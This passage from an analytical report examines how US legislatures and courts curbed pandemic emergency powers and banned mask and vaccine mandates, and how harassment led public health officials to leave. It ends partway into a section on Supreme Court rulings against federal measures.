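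Legislators did so as soon as they met in 2021. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021) sets out the four measures:

- House Bill 1 allowed most businesses to stay open in an emergency if they followed either the state's rules or federal health guidance, which in practice let each business choose the looser of the two.
- Senate Bill 1 ended many emergency orders after 30 days unless the legislature extended them, and barred the governor from renewing an expired one. It also required the attorney general's approval before the governor could suspend a statute.
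- Senate Bill 2 put a 30-day limit on emergency regulations about in-person meetings and quarantine.
- House Joint Resolution 77, passed at the end of March, extended many of Beshear's existing orders for 30 to 90 days and ended all his other COVID-19 orders, including a mask requirement.

Beshear vetoed all four, and legislators overrode him each time. An override in Kentucky takes only a simple majority of each chamber, and Republicans held nearly three-quarters of the seats. Legislators could therefore withdraw a power almost as easily as they had granted it.

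The 30-day limit had a greater effect in Kentucky than it would in a state with a full-time legislature. Kentucky's constitution requires the regular session to end by 30 March in odd-numbered years and by 15 April in even-numbered ones, and only the governor can call a special session. An order issued in May expires in June unless the governor calls legislators back and persuades them to extend it.

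Beshear sued. On 3 March 2021 a judge in Franklin County temporarily blocked the three bills because they raised serious questions about the separation of powers. He later blocked the joint resolution too, under which the original declaration of March 2020 would have expired on 28 June. The declaration and the orders that depended on it instead lasted through the summer.

The Kentucky Supreme Court ended this arrangement on 21 August 2021 in *Cameron v. Beshear*, with all seven justices agreeing that the judge should not have issued the injunction. Justice VanMeter wrote that the governor has only the emergency powers that the constitution lists or the legislature grants. Governor Beshear had objected to sharing the power to suspend statutes with the attorney general. VanMeter replied that the state's bill of rights gives this power to the General Assembly, so legislators may divide it as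 they like. He also thought that blocking a validly enacted law harms the public, because legislators have already decided where the public interest lies.

The justices did not decide whether the 30-day limit is constitutional. Beshear argued that it would force him to call the legislature back every month, although the constitution leaves special sessions to the governor's judgment. VanMeter did not find this credible, since legislators had just extended some orders for 90 days, but he said the parties had not argued the question adequately. Justice Lisabeth Hughes, joined by the chief justice, was more worried. She called the limit a "kill switch" because it leaves the executive powerless after 30 days unless the governor calls a special session. She knew of no precedent for it in Kentucky law and wanted the trial court to examine it.

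The ruling meant that most of Beshear's orders would expire once the judge lifted the injunction, including the emergency declaration, on which federal money depended. Kentucky's hospitals had more COVID-19 patients that week than at any earlier point in the pandemic. According to Louisville Public Media's *Beshear, Lawmakers Discussing Possible Coronavirus Special Session*, Robert Stivers, the Republican president of the state senate, conceded that there might be reasons to keep the declaration, such as protecting those funds, but thought his party was unlikely to accept a statewide mask mandate.

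Beshear called a special session, which opened on 7 September and lasted three days. On the first day, legislators waived their rule that a bill must be read on three separate days and passed a resolution extending the declaration and many orders to 15 January 2022, when they would be back in regular session. The House vote was 92–3, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *Measure to extend several of Kentucky's emergency executive orders receives final passage* (2021), and Beshear signed the resolution that evening. It kept 28 executive orders and 29 administrative actions, in full or in part. All other COVID-19 orders ended immediately.

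Legislators then passed bills that ended the mask mandates in public schools and child care and barred similar statewide mandates until 2023. Louisville Public Media (2021) reported that House Speaker David Osborne wanted local governments to make such decisions. Beshear vetoed two bills, but legislators overrode both vetoes, as Lagadinos and Carter reported for the Kentucky Association of Counties. By then, Kentucky's legislature had overridden six vetoes on emergency powers in a year, so the Temple center's national total of seven looks low.

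Kentucky's legislators had their own reasons to keep parts of the emergency response, and the 30-day limit forced them to decide which parts. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the emergency simply ended after *Fabick*. The Kentucky legislators kept the declaration and most of the administrative measures but removed the school mask requirement, which Beshear considered a priority, during the worst wave the state's hospitals had seen. Anyone who thought school masks were saving lives could consider that a serious harm, but voters could hold their own representatives responsible for the decision.

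The rule also applied to emergencies unrelated to disease. After tornadoes and other storms in December 2021, Beshear issued emergency orders, and legislators extended them to 15 April 2022 with the Kentucky General Assembly's *HJR 29* (2022). The resolution went from introduction to the governor's signature in five days, but legislators were already in the capital because the regular session had just begun. After a tornado in late April, when the session is over, a governor would have to call them back. The amendment that voters rejected in November 2022 would have let legislative leaders call them back themselves.

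### Indiana

Indiana's legislators had the same difficulty as Kentucky's, since their constitution also gives the governor the power to call special sessions. They tried to give themselves that power by statute. House Bill 1123 let the Legislative Council, which has eight members from each chamber, call the whole legislature into an "emergency session" by resolution if the governor had declared a statewide emergency and the council thought it needed legislative action. Governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, vetoed the bill as unconstitutional on 9 April 2021. The Republican legislature overrode the veto, and he sued on 27 April.

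The state's attorney general then tried to have the suit thrown out by arguing that a governor may not hire his own lawyers without the attorney general's consent. The courts rejected that argument, but the trial judge upheld the law. Holcomb appealed, and all five justices of the Indiana Supreme Court ruled for him in *Holcomb v. Bray* (2022).

Chief Justice Loretta Rush relied on a clause in Indiana's constitution that says the length and frequency of legislative sessions "shall be fixed by law". She reasoned that a resolution by 16 members is not a law, because only the full legislature can make one, and only while it is in session. The statute also let the council call a session while the legislature was out, a power that the constitution gives only to the governor. Rush found support in the clause's history. In 1967 a study committee recommended that legislators be able to call themselves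 into special session, but the legislators chose the "fixed by law" wording for their proposed amendment instead.

The decision had little practical effect on the legislature. According to Inside INdiana Business' *Indiana court strikes down emergency law fought by governor*, legislative leaders had never tried to call an emergency session under the law. Rush also noted that legislators may schedule extra sessions by passing an ordinary law while in session. The ruling did not concern expiry dates, so Indiana's legislators could still try Kentucky's method, which requires the governor to call the legislature into session if he wants to keep his emergency powers.

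### Ohio

Under Ohio's SB 22, a health order stays in force unless legislators vote to end it, whereas an order in Kentucky lapses unless they vote to keep it. *Ohio Legislature Overrides DeWine's Veto On Public Health Order Bill* (Ideastream Public Media, 2021) reports that legislators can cancel a health order after 11 days and a state of emergency after 30, and that a state of emergency ends after 90 days in any case. Cancelling a health order takes a resolution passed by a simple majority. The health department may not then issue the same or a similar order for 60 days, as Davis and colleagues explain, though the governor can ask the legislature for permission.

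Ohio's method restricts a governor less, at least for the first 90 days, because his orders stay in place if the legislature is divided or absent. SB 22 was still a severe law, mainly because of its other provisions. Governor Mike DeWine, also a Republican, vetoed it on 23 March 2021, and County News Online (2021) printed his reasons in full.

DeWine's best argument was about quarantine. Under SB 22, health officials could order people to isolate or quarantine only if they had a medical diagnosis or had been in direct contact with someone who did. In January 2020, two students had returned to Miami University in Ohio from Wuhan. Ohio had no test for the virus, and federal laboratory results took more than five days. The county health department asked the students to quarantine, and they agreed. DeWine wrote that if they had refused, SB 22 would have prevented officials from forcing them to.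 The same would apply to someone with symptoms of Ebola who was still waiting for a diagnosis.

He also objected that the bill would stop local health departments from issuing orders to whole classes of people. If a department traced an E. coli outbreak to one supplier's lettuce but did not know which restaurants had bought it, the department could not order all the supplier's customers to throw the lettuce away. The bill would also let people sue the state for damages over emergency orders in any county. DeWine pointed out that this would cover orders issued after a flood or during a prison riot. He also thought parts of the bill violated the constitution's rules on how laws are made, an objection similar to the one that had succeeded in Pennsylvania.

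Ohio legislators overrode the governor's veto the next day, by 23–10 in the senate and 62–35 in the house. An override takes three-fifths of each chamber, so the house had two more votes than it needed.

### The case for the limits and the case against

Supporters' arguments were mostly about who should decide. Jena Powell, an Ohio representative, said no branch of government should have unlimited authority over the livelihoods of more than eleven million people. Some Ohio Republicans also felt that DeWine had picked "winners" and "losers" when he decided which businesses could open, according to *Legislature Limits Governor's Emergency Powers, Overriding Veto on SB 22* (Caprez, Warner and Book, 2021). Indiana's legislators said their bill would give residents a voice during an emergency. KFF Health News thought the American Legislative Exchange Council's model bill had inspired dozens of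 state bills, which suggests some national coordination. But the complaint about business closures concerned specific local decisions, and people who had lost income could have made it without a model bill.

Health lawyers' main objection was that the laws would slow the response to the next outbreak. Moran-McCabe and Baumle, writing within about a year of most of the laws, argued that officials need to act quickly and flexibly and that the next emergency may look nothing like COVID-19. They predicted that delay would probably do the most harm in Black, Indigenous and other communities that the pandemic had already hit hardest. They found no study of how these laws had affected health, and they considered the research on masks and closures too weak to show exactly which measures work and how well. They also thought it too early for firm conclusions about how to divide emergency powers between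 the branches of government.

Health lawyers accept time limits in principle. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* (2024), an article from a partnership of public health law organizations, acknowledges that officials can abuse these powers. Moran-McCabe and Baumle take six principles for reform from the law professor Lindsay Wiley, one of which is that health officials' powers should have time limits but be renewable. The dispute is over who renews the powers, and what happens if the legislature isn't there to vote.

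The objection about speed applies much more strongly to Ohio's restriction on quarantine than to Kentucky's time limit. Kentucky's law leaves a governor free to act for 30 days, which covers the period when delay does the most harm. Ohio's restriction applies from the first day, when officials know least about a new disease and may have no test for it.

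## Bans on mask and vaccine mandates and on local health orders

Ohio's restriction on quarantine removes part of a power instead of limiting how long an official may use it. Several states did the same with mask and vaccine mandates. Under Kentucky's time limit, a governor can order people to wear masks on the first day of an outbreak, and legislators can extend the order if they agree. Under a ban, officials cannot require masks until the full legislature changes the law, even if the governor, the health officer and the leaders of the legislature all agree that there is an emergency.

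Repealing a ban could take a long time in Montana between the legislature's biennial sessions, because the poll of members that can extend an emergency declaration can't repeal a statute. In some states, a governor who can suspend statutes in an emergency might be able to set a ban aside. Idaho's governor probably could not, given the limits legislators put on him in 2021.

A few bans have an exception for emergencies. Oklahoma lets schools require masks while a governor's state of emergency is in force. Tennessee's exception requires both a state of emergency and a 14-day rate of at least 1,000 new COVID-19 infections per 100,000 residents. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* calls this standard "incredibly difficult to meet", since the seven-day rate passed 1,000 only in the Omicron wave. But if the state adds up infections over the 14 days,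 two weeks with 500 infections per 100,000 residents each would be enough.

Time limits restrict only the government, but many of the bans also restrict private businesses. A law that stops employers from requiring vaccination adds a new regulation of business without reducing anyone's emergency powers, though legislators justified it as protecting people's freedom from mandates.

### COVID-19 or any disease

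Many of the early bans covered only COVID-19. Arizona and Arkansas, for example, barred government bodies from requiring COVID-19 vaccination, which leaves officials free to respond differently to another disease. The laws in Montana and Idaho apply to all vaccines.

Florida's current law falls in between. According to Proskauer's *Florida expands ban on vaccination testing and masking mandates* (2023), a law firm's summary, the law covers COVID-19 vaccines, all vaccines that use messenger RNA (the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna shots), and all vaccines under an emergency use authorization, which federal regulators grant to release a product before full approval. The first vaccine against a new disease would probably be released this way, so the provision would matter most in the first months of a new pandemic. Montana has a similar provision.

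### Florida and the Leon County dispute

Florida's 2021 "vaccine passport" law barred businesses and governments from requiring people to show proof of COVID-19 vaccination. Its limits on counties and cities were a form of preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from acting. Local governments get their powers from the state, so they have little defense when the legislature takes one back.

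Leon County, Florida, began requiring its employees to get vaccinated on 28 July 2021. State health officials warned that this was illegal, but the county kept the requirement and in early October dismissed 14 employees who had not complied. On 12 October the Florida Department of Health (2021) announced a fine of more than $3.5 million for 714 violations, or about $5,000 each.

The county had a reasonable defense. WFSU (2021), the local public broadcaster, reported that the law barred governments from requiring proof of vaccination "to gain access to, entry upon, or service from their operations". Those words describe a visitor to a county office better than an employee. The county asked for a formal administrative hearing.

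Before the dispute was over, legislators met in a special session in November and prohibited counties from requiring employees to get vaccinated, effective 18 November. The county promised to follow the new law but maintained that its requirement had been legal under the old one, according to The Star News Network's *State of Florida Settles with Leon County over Vaccine Mandate* (2021). In December the commissioners voted unanimously for a settlement that dismissed the fine, according to WTXL's *Leon Co. Commissioners vote unanimously to settle with state*.

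The settlement left open whether the original law covered county employees. By then the answer hardly mattered, because the state could rewrite its law faster than the county could litigate. Gainesville had already rescinded a similar requirement in September (Axios, *Florida fines county $3.5 million for implementing vaccine mandates*, 2021). Norwegian Cruise Line won an injunction against the 2021 law, but a federal appeals court overturned the injunction in October 2022.

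In May 2023 Governor Ron DeSantis signed a broader law, SB 252. It bars businesses, governments, and public and private schools from requiring masks, COVID-19 tests or any of the vaccines it covers. The 2021 law's rule for businesses protected only customers, but SB 252 bars businesses from discriminating against anyone over vaccination status. SB 252 also amended the section under which the state had fined Leon County. The enrolled text of the Florida Legislature's *CS for SB 252* (2023) removes the sunset clause that legislators had put on parts of their earlier ban.

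### Iowa

Iowa's HF 847, also from 2021, is mostly about schools. Public school districts and accredited private schools may not require employees, students or visitors to wear masks, unless a class or activity needs them or another law requires them. The ban applies to any disease. Cities and counties may not make property owners adopt mask rules stricter than the state's. Shop owners in Iowa can still choose to require masks, which Florida no longer allows.

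The Iowa ban has no fine of its own, but Tennessee's education commissioner can withhold money from school districts that spend state funds on mask mandates.

Iowa's ban does not override other laws, so parents of children with disabilities argued that federal disability law required masks around their children. A federal judge blocked the ban in September 2021. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the parents lacked standing to sue because a general risk of catching COVID-19 was not enough. The ban survived, and the case ended without settling when disability law can require masks in a school.

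### Montana

Montana's HB 702 (2021) made vaccination status a protected category in the state's Human Rights Act. Businesses, employers and governments may not refuse someone a job, a service or a license because the person is unvaccinated. Schools and daycares are exempt. Hospitals may ask workers about their vaccination status, assume that those who don't answer are unvaccinated, and take "reasonable accommodation measures" to protect patients. This exception doesn't cover private doctors' offices. Violators may have to repair the harm they caused and can face civil suits and criminal penalties.

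Under HB 702, an employer may not fire someone for being unvaccinated, but the Montana Supreme Court's *Netzer, Krautter & Brown, P.C. v. State of Montana* (2025) notes that the employer may require everyone on the premises to wear a mask.

A hospital system, two medical practices, the state medical association and several patients with weak immune systems challenged HB 702 in federal court, arguing that federal law preempted it. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers. If a nurse with a weak immune system asked to work only with vaccinated colleagues, her employer would need to know who was vaccinated and assign staff accordingly, which HB 702 seemed to forbid. A federal judge agreed that the two laws conflicted, and blocked HB 702 in all health care settings.

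The Ninth Circuit reversed him in *Montana Medical Association v. Knudsen* (2024). The challengers had asked for a ruling that covered every health care setting, so they had to show that the law could not validly apply in any of them. Judge Daniel Bress concluded that they had shown only a hypothetical conflict with federal law, not a real one in any specific case. The court left room for a narrower challenge, and Judge Margaret McKeown, who agreed with the result, wrote that federal law probably overrode HB 702 in some circumstances. A hospital that faced an actual request it could not meet might therefore still win.

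The Montana Supreme Court upheld HB 702 in November 2025, in a case brought by a law firm. The justices ruled mainly that the bill's title had given fair notice of its contents. They also revived the law's ban on requiring emergency-use vaccines, which a lower court had struck down. They did not rule on whether the law violated equal protection or the state's constitutional right to a clean and healthful environment, because the firm had not properly argued either claim on appeal.

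### Idaho

Idaho's law is the broadest of the four. In 2023 legislators restricted requirements for coronavirus vaccines, and in 2025 they rewrote that law to cover any "medical intervention". Healthbeat's *Idaho's Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025) summarizes the term as any procedure, drug, device or action used to diagnose, prevent or treat disease, which includes tests and masks as well as vaccines.

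Governor Brad Little, a Republican, vetoed the first version because he feared it would stop schools from sending home children with measles or other highly contagious conditions. The state senate voted 20–14 to override him, short of the two-thirds it needed, according to Idaho Reports (2025). Legislators changed the provisions on schools and passed a new bill on 4 April, the last day of the session. Little signed it two minutes after the senate adjourned, according to Idaho Education News' *Statehouse roundup, 4.4.25* (2025).

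The *Idaho Medical Freedom Act* binds state, county and local officials, schools, daycares and private businesses. It has exceptions for federal requirements, some foreign travel, and employers that receive Medicare or Medicaid money. Employers may still require customary protective equipment, but not masks or vaccines introduced during the pandemic. The attorney general or a county prosecutor can ask a court to stop a violation and can recover legal costs. No appellate court appears to have ruled on the act yet.

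Schools kept their power to send sick pupils home, and the state's school immunization law remains in place. But the act provides that "under no circumstance" may anyone exclude a healthy person during an outbreak because of vaccination status. This removes a standard measure against measles, which people can spread before the rash appears. In 2026 the Idaho Legislature considered a bill that would stop local governments and schools from even recommending a medical intervention unless a state statute expressly allowed it.

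### School vaccine requirements

State legislators have been much more cautious about changing the older vaccine requirements for schoolchildren. In *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority*, Briggs, Platt and Zellers tracked 196 bills from the 2023 sessions on school vaccination and on who may give vaccines. Only 11 passed, and eight of those let more kinds of health workers vaccinate people. The other three were Florida's SB 252, whose school provisions covered only the pandemic-era vaccines, and two companion bills in Tennessee that ended all vaccine requirements for home-schooled children.

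Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced in September 2025 that he wanted to end every vaccine mandate in the state. He could not do it alone because state law requires children to be vaccinated against polio, diphtheria, measles, mumps, rubella, whooping cough and tetanus before they start school. The health department added four more by rule: hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and *Haemophilus influenzae* type b. CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions* (2026) reported that no legislator filed a bill in 2026 to repeal the statutory requirements, and that a bill to widen exemptions passed the senate but failed in the house.

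In August 2026 the department proposed repealing its own four requirements. Family physicians and parents of medically fragile children filed challenges, arguing that the department exceeded its authority and broke rulemaking procedure, partly by leaving the proposal for 225 days when the limit was 180. An administrative judge, David Watkins, combined the cases and scheduled a hearing for the week of 14 December. DeSantis leaves office on 5 January, and if the department wins before then, the repeal can take effect without his successor's approval, according to a lawyer for two medical groups in WLRN's *'Ambitious' timeline means DeSantis could pass new vax rules* (2026). In November Watkins refused to limit the number of plaintiffs (Sexton, 2026, *Number of plaintiffs in vaccine rule challenge grows by two*). All of the requirements were still in force at that point.

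Florida's legislators had banned mask and COVID-19 vaccine mandates twice, but they did not change the school vaccine requirements when the governor asked them to. This suggests that the backlash in Florida's legislature was mostly against pandemic measures rather than vaccination. The repeal would also be easier to undo than a statutory ban, because a later administration could restore the requirements by rule.

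Even so, the share of Florida kindergartners who had completed their vaccinations fell from 93.3 percent in 2020 to 88.9 percent in the 2025–26 school year, according to WLRN's *Florida's surgeon general wanted to repeal vaccine mandates* (2026). The authority to require the vaccines had not changed, but fewer parents were complying.

### The arguments for and against the bans

The most basic argument for these bans is that people should decide what goes into their own bodies, and parents what goes into their children's. Ladapo has said he has no right to make that choice for another family. Opponents reply that an infected person endangers others, and Healthbeat's article cites *Jacobson*, the 1905 smallpox case. *Jacobson* is a good answer to the claim that mandates are always unconstitutional, but it does not help opponents challenge a ban, because the Court allowed states to require vaccination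 without obliging them to.

Supporters of the bans also argue that mandates take away people's livelihoods. The Florida Legislature's *Discrimination by governmental and business entities based on health care choices* includes a finding that society suffers when healthy people can't take jobs because of their vaccination status. The 14 employees in Leon County are an example. But the bans shift some of the burden to other people, such as a patient with a weak immune system who has to use a clinic where the staff may be unvaccinated. They also override employers who prefer a vaccinated workforce.

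A statewide ban gives businesses and families one rule instead of a different one in each county. In Iowa, however, that rule is an upper limit, since local governments may not be stricter than the state. Kentucky's Republican house speaker took the opposite view in 2021 and wanted to leave masks to local governments. Many legislators seem to have cared less about which level of government decided than about whether it could impose a mandate.

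Both sides of the debate over schools appeal to parents' rights. Supporters of the Idaho act want parents to be able to refuse a vaccine without their healthy child missing weeks of school. In his veto message, Little argued that the first bill took away parents' freedom to keep their children healthy at school. The final act settled his complaint about sick pupils, but parents still can't count on a school to keep an exposed, unvaccinated classmate at home until the danger has passed.

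## Harassment and departures of public health officials

From 2021, legislatures passed time limits and bans that narrowed emergency powers. Health departments also lost people who could have used the powers that remained. Hundreds of state and local health leaders left their jobs during the pandemic, many after receiving abuse and threats over the restrictions.

Early in the pandemic, Mello, Greene and Sharfstein (2020), in *Attacks on Public Health Officials During COVID-19*, counted at least 27 health officers in 13 states who had resigned or lost their jobs. KFF Health News and the Associated Press kept a running list of state and local leaders who had left, which had at least 181 names by December 2020, according to The Nation's Health, and 303 by September 2021. The New York Times counted more than 500 departures of top health officials at about the same time, according to CIDRAP News'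 *Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic*. The two totals differ so much perhaps because the newsrooms defined "leader" differently.

### The Johns Hopkins study

*Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward, Stone and colleagues, American Journal of Public Health, 2022) is the most detailed study of the first ten months of the pandemic. The Johns Hopkins University team combined a survey with a search of news reports covering March 2020 to January 2021.

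The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) sent the survey to 2,430 local health departments, and 583 answered. Respondents marked which kinds of harassment had happened since March 2020, from abusive posts to vandalism, and whether the target was the department, its leader or other staff. Of those, 335, or 57 percent, reported at least one kind. The study's total of 1,499 "harassment experiences" is a count of these answers, not of incidents. A director would add one to the total whether they got two abusive emails or 200.

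Most of the harassment was verbal. A third of the leaders reported general abuse on social media, and 30 percent reported hostile messages addressed to them personally. Nine percent reported threats to their own safety or their family's, and 2 percent reported demonstrations at a home or other private place.

To count departures, the researchers started from the KFF Health News and Associated Press list, compared it with reports to NACCHO, and searched local news, board minutes and social media. They found that 222 officials had left their posts, of whom 120 resigned, 58 retired, 20 were fired and 24 left in some other way. The accounts of 80 departures, or 36 percent, mentioned harassment. CIDRAP News misreported this figure as a third of public health leaders leaving because of threats. The figure covers only officials who left, a much smaller group than all public health leaders, and the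 study does not show that harassment caused their departures.

The survey's response rate was only 24 percent. Ward and colleagues thought that departments with the worst experiences might have been more eager to answer, or too overwhelmed to answer, so the 57 percent could be too high or too low. The survey also left out state health departments and had relatively few replies from the West.

The data on departures have a different weakness, as they offer no fair comparison between officials who were harassed and officials who were not. The researchers looked for departures and threatened departures, and found 222 officials who left and 34 who stayed. Of those 34, 32 were reported to have been harassed, which is probably why they made the news. The study also gives no normal rate of turnover to compare with the 222 departures. Some of these officials would have left anyway, since at least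 15 of the local officials who retired had been in the job for 16 years or more.

Ward and colleagues warned that the link between harassment and departures "may not be as direct" as it first appears. Of the 30 officials in the news reports who had received direct threats, only 10 left. In the survey, 25 departments, about 4 percent, had lost a leader because of political pressure or conflict over the COVID-19 response. That may be an undercount if departments that had just lost their leader were less likely to reply.

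### Harassment and the wish to leave

Surveys of the wider workforce come closer to linking harassment with turnover. According to the de Beaumont Foundation, one in six respondents to the 2021 Public Health Workforce Interests and Needs Survey said that people outside their department had bullied, threatened or harassed them because of their work. In *The Role of Harassment in the Mental Well-being*, McCall, Alford and colleagues (2022) used a nationally representative sample of local health workers from the same survey. Workers who had been harassed rated their mental health lower and were more likely to intend to leave.

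The survey covered people who still worked in health departments, so it could only measure whether they planned to leave, although NACCHO described many of the harassed workers as leaving public health altogether. It also recorded harassment and plans at the same time, and workers who were already exhausted and unhappy might have been more likely both to want to leave and to remember a hostile encounter as harassment.

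The share of workers affected depends heavily on what a survey asks and whom it samples. For *Workplace Violence and the Mental Health of Public Health Workers During COVID-19*, Tiesman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) surveyed a convenience sample (whoever could be reached and chose to answer) in April 2021. About a third reported some form of workplace violence, which the researchers defined to include stigma.

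*Threats to public health workers* (Horney, Harjivan and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of health department staff in 23 states in the fall of 2020 and the summer of 2021. The share who said that someone in their agency had received personal threats rose from 25 percent to 41 percent. That is an increase of about two-thirds, though a university news article with the same title (Cherry, 2023) called it nearly a doubling. Because the question was about anyone in the agency, threats to one director could account for many of the answers.

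The Delaware group also asked about burnout and career plans in *Public Health Workforce Burnout in the COVID-19 Response in the U.S.* (Stone, Kintziger and colleagues, 2021). Two-thirds of the 225 workers who responded reported burnout. Looking back, 85 percent said that in January 2020 they had planned to stay in public health for at least three more years. By September 2020, only 62 percent planned to. Memory may have exaggerated the drop, and the researchers recruited through professional networks and social media, where the unhappiest workers may have been the most willing to take part.

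The follow-up, *Burnout among public health workers during the COVID-19 response* (Scales, Kintziger and colleagues, 2024), compared the answers of 80 people who had completed both surveys. According to the abstract, burnout rose, but the paper's own breakdown shows it falling from about 71 percent of the 80 to 59 percent. Slightly more than half had burnout in both surveys, 20 percent only in the first, and 7.5 percent only in the second.

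*Local public health under threat* (Royster, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports on four focus groups held in the fall of 2022 with 16 leaders of local health departments. Participants described physical attacks, packages containing feces, and threats to cut their department's funding, according to NACCHO (2024). They blamed most of the harassment on people who saw mask and vaccine mandates as violations of their freedom, and on changing social norms that seemed to make harassment acceptable. All the participants were still in their posts, so their accounts can help explain what made the job bearable but not why others left.

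Individual accounts of why officials left or stayed often include more than one cause. Kris Ehresmann, a senior official at the Minnesota Department of Health, told CIDRAP News that she got hate mail every day and that threats pushed her into early retirement in 2022. She had already been thinking about retiring. Jeff Duchin, the health officer for Seattle and King County, stayed in his job during the worst of it, even though people came to his house to threaten him. He said the sheriff had given him good support.

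### How the public saw it

Some survey evidence supports the focus groups' view that norms had changed. *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* (Topazian, McGinty and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the same 1,086 adults in November 2020 and again in July and August 2021. When asked how far it was justified to harass health officials for closing businesses, 20 percent answered "a moderate amount" or more in 2020, and 25 percent did in 2021. For threatening officials, the share rose from 15 to 21 percent.

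In November 2020, Republicans and Democrats did not differ measurably in whether they thought harassing public health officials was justified. By the following summer, 34 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats thought it was. The share who accepted threats also rose among people who trusted science a lot, from 7 to 15 percent.

The increase in support for harassment was barely statistically significant. Most businesses had reopened by then, so the researchers had also changed the wording to the past tense, and some people may have reported what they used to think. Some of the hostility was probably not about health, since nearly everyone who said in November 2020 that attacks on health officials were justified said the same of attacks on politicians who "fail to do what's best for America". Few people who say threats are justified will ever make one, but a health officer deciding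 whether to close restaurants again would still have reason to think about that 21 percent.

### When lost authority and lost staff go together

David Welsh, an Indiana county health officer, could still issue orders after a law let county commissioners overrule him, but residents stopped reporting violations, so he had less to act on. Welsh told KFF Health News, in an article that Truthout reprinted, that commissioners in another Indiana county had already overridden their health department's mask mandate. He was thinking of stepping down after more than 25 years in the job. The law did not address staffing, but it could have led the county to lose its most experienced health official.

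*Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cain, Hunt and colleagues, 2022) counted 51 local officials, from 41 of the state's 105 counties, who left their posts between March 2020 and August 2021. Twelve former officials agreed to talk to the researchers. One explained that before the legislature let county boards overrule health officers, a board could hire and fire a health officer but could not tell her what to do.

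Many of the twelve officials gave their commissioners' lack of support as one of the main reasons for leaving, and several said that support would have been a key factor in staying. The threats they received included death threats and what one official believed was the poisoning of her dog, but most of the twelve said they had not been very afraid for their safety. One said that her sheriff, who was responsible for enforcing quarantine and isolation orders, refused to help because he thought they infringed on civil liberties, so she had the legal power to quarantine people but nobody to enforce it. These accounts come from a small group who volunteered to speak, and the commissioners might describe events differently.

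Elected officials can also remove a health officer without changing any statutes. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* (Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge, 2026) analyzed 50 newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023 and found 87 incidents, including 28 violent threats from the public and 11 firings. The paper counts firings as harassment, which is a broad use of the word, and newspapers favor dramatic cases. One case was that of Michelle Fiscus, the former medical director of Tennessee's vaccine program, who sued the state and said it had fired her for promoting vaccination to adolescents. A firing like that warns every other health official in the state.

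The timing of the departures suggests that the new laws were not the main reason people left. The 222 departures in Ward and colleagues' data occurred by January 2021, before most of the laws passed, so those laws cannot explain them. The KFF Health News and Associated Press list grew by about 20 names a month up to December 2020 and by about 13 a month over the next nine months, when legislatures were busiest. Reporters may have searched less hard in 2021, but the list shows no wave of resignations set off by the laws.

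In some places, health officials left before legislators cut public health powers, which made the cuts easier to pass. When North Dakota's legislature took up a long list of bills against public health powers in January 2021, the state had no health director to argue against them, because three had resigned in 2020. Renae Moch, the public health director in Bismarck, testified against a ban on mask mandates and then received a large amount of hate mail and many demands for her dismissal. Legislators passed the ban over the governor's veto. Health departments elsewhere had little time to lobby because they were running the largest vaccination campaign in US history.

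### Budget cuts and legal protection

Harassment only partly explains why health departments were short of staff. Stone and colleagues cite estimates that government health agencies had lost 20 percent of their workforce, about 34,000 jobs, since 2008, and that 62 percent of local departments had flat or shrinking budgets. *A qualitative analysis of public health officials' experience in California during COVID-19* (Burke, Distler and colleagues, 2023) reports that funding for public health emergency preparedness fell by about half between 2003 and 2021, after inflation, and most of that decline came before the protests outside health officers' homes.

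Budget cuts reduce the number of nurses and contact tracers, while the harassment that Ward and colleagues recorded was often aimed at the person in charge. A department that loses its leader may have to share one with other counties, as happened in Colorado, Washington and Montana, and a shared director has less time for each county. More money would help fill junior posts, but it would not by itself persuade an experienced doctor to take a job in which the last two directors got death threats.

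Legal protection is aimed at threats against officials. Maryland already had a law against threatening public officials, and in 2022 legislators considered a bill to extend it to health officers. Another bill would have protected workers in hospitals and local health departments. Neither passed, although the Maryland Association of Counties (MACo) had made the issue one of its four priorities that year, according to its *Johns Hopkins Study* (2022). NACCHO has asked local authorities to investigate threats and prosecute where warranted, which depends more on sheriffs and prosecutors than on new statutes. Duchin had a sheriff who helped him. A law against threats would have helped the Kansas officials much less, because their main complaint was about their own county commissioners.

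## The Supreme Court and federal pandemic measures

States ran most of the pandemic response, but federal agencies issued a few nationwide measures. In 2021 and 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked two of the largest, an eviction ban and a workplace vaccination rule. The justices ruled that the statutes the agencies relied on, which Congress had written in broad terms decades earlier, did not clearly authorize the measures. They did not strike down the statutes themselves.

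Lawyers now call this reasoning the major questions doctrine. It requires an agency or president to point to clear authorization from Congress for an action of vast economic or political significance. The nondelegation doctrine, which Michigan's highest court used against Governor Whitmer, limits what power a legislature may delegate, whereas the major questions doctrine only requires Congress to delegate it clearly.

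In his dissent from *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on President Trump's emergency tariffs, Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained when the major questions doctrine changes the outcome of a case. It does so when the government takes a major action under a statute whose general words cover the action but don't mention it. The government would ordinarily win such a case, but under the doctrine it loses unless it can show that Congress clearly authorized the action. It can still use the statute for lesser actions. Emergency statutes are especially exposed to the doctrine because Congress tends to write them in general words when it can't know what the next emergency will require.

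### Evictions

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from federally backed rental housing for 120 days. After that ban lapsed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a wider one in September, reasoning that evicted tenants would crowd into shelters or other people's homes and spread the virus. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, by a month, and the CDC then extended it several times on its own.

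The CDC relied on a 1944 law that allows regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases. The law's next sentence lists examples, such as fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures".

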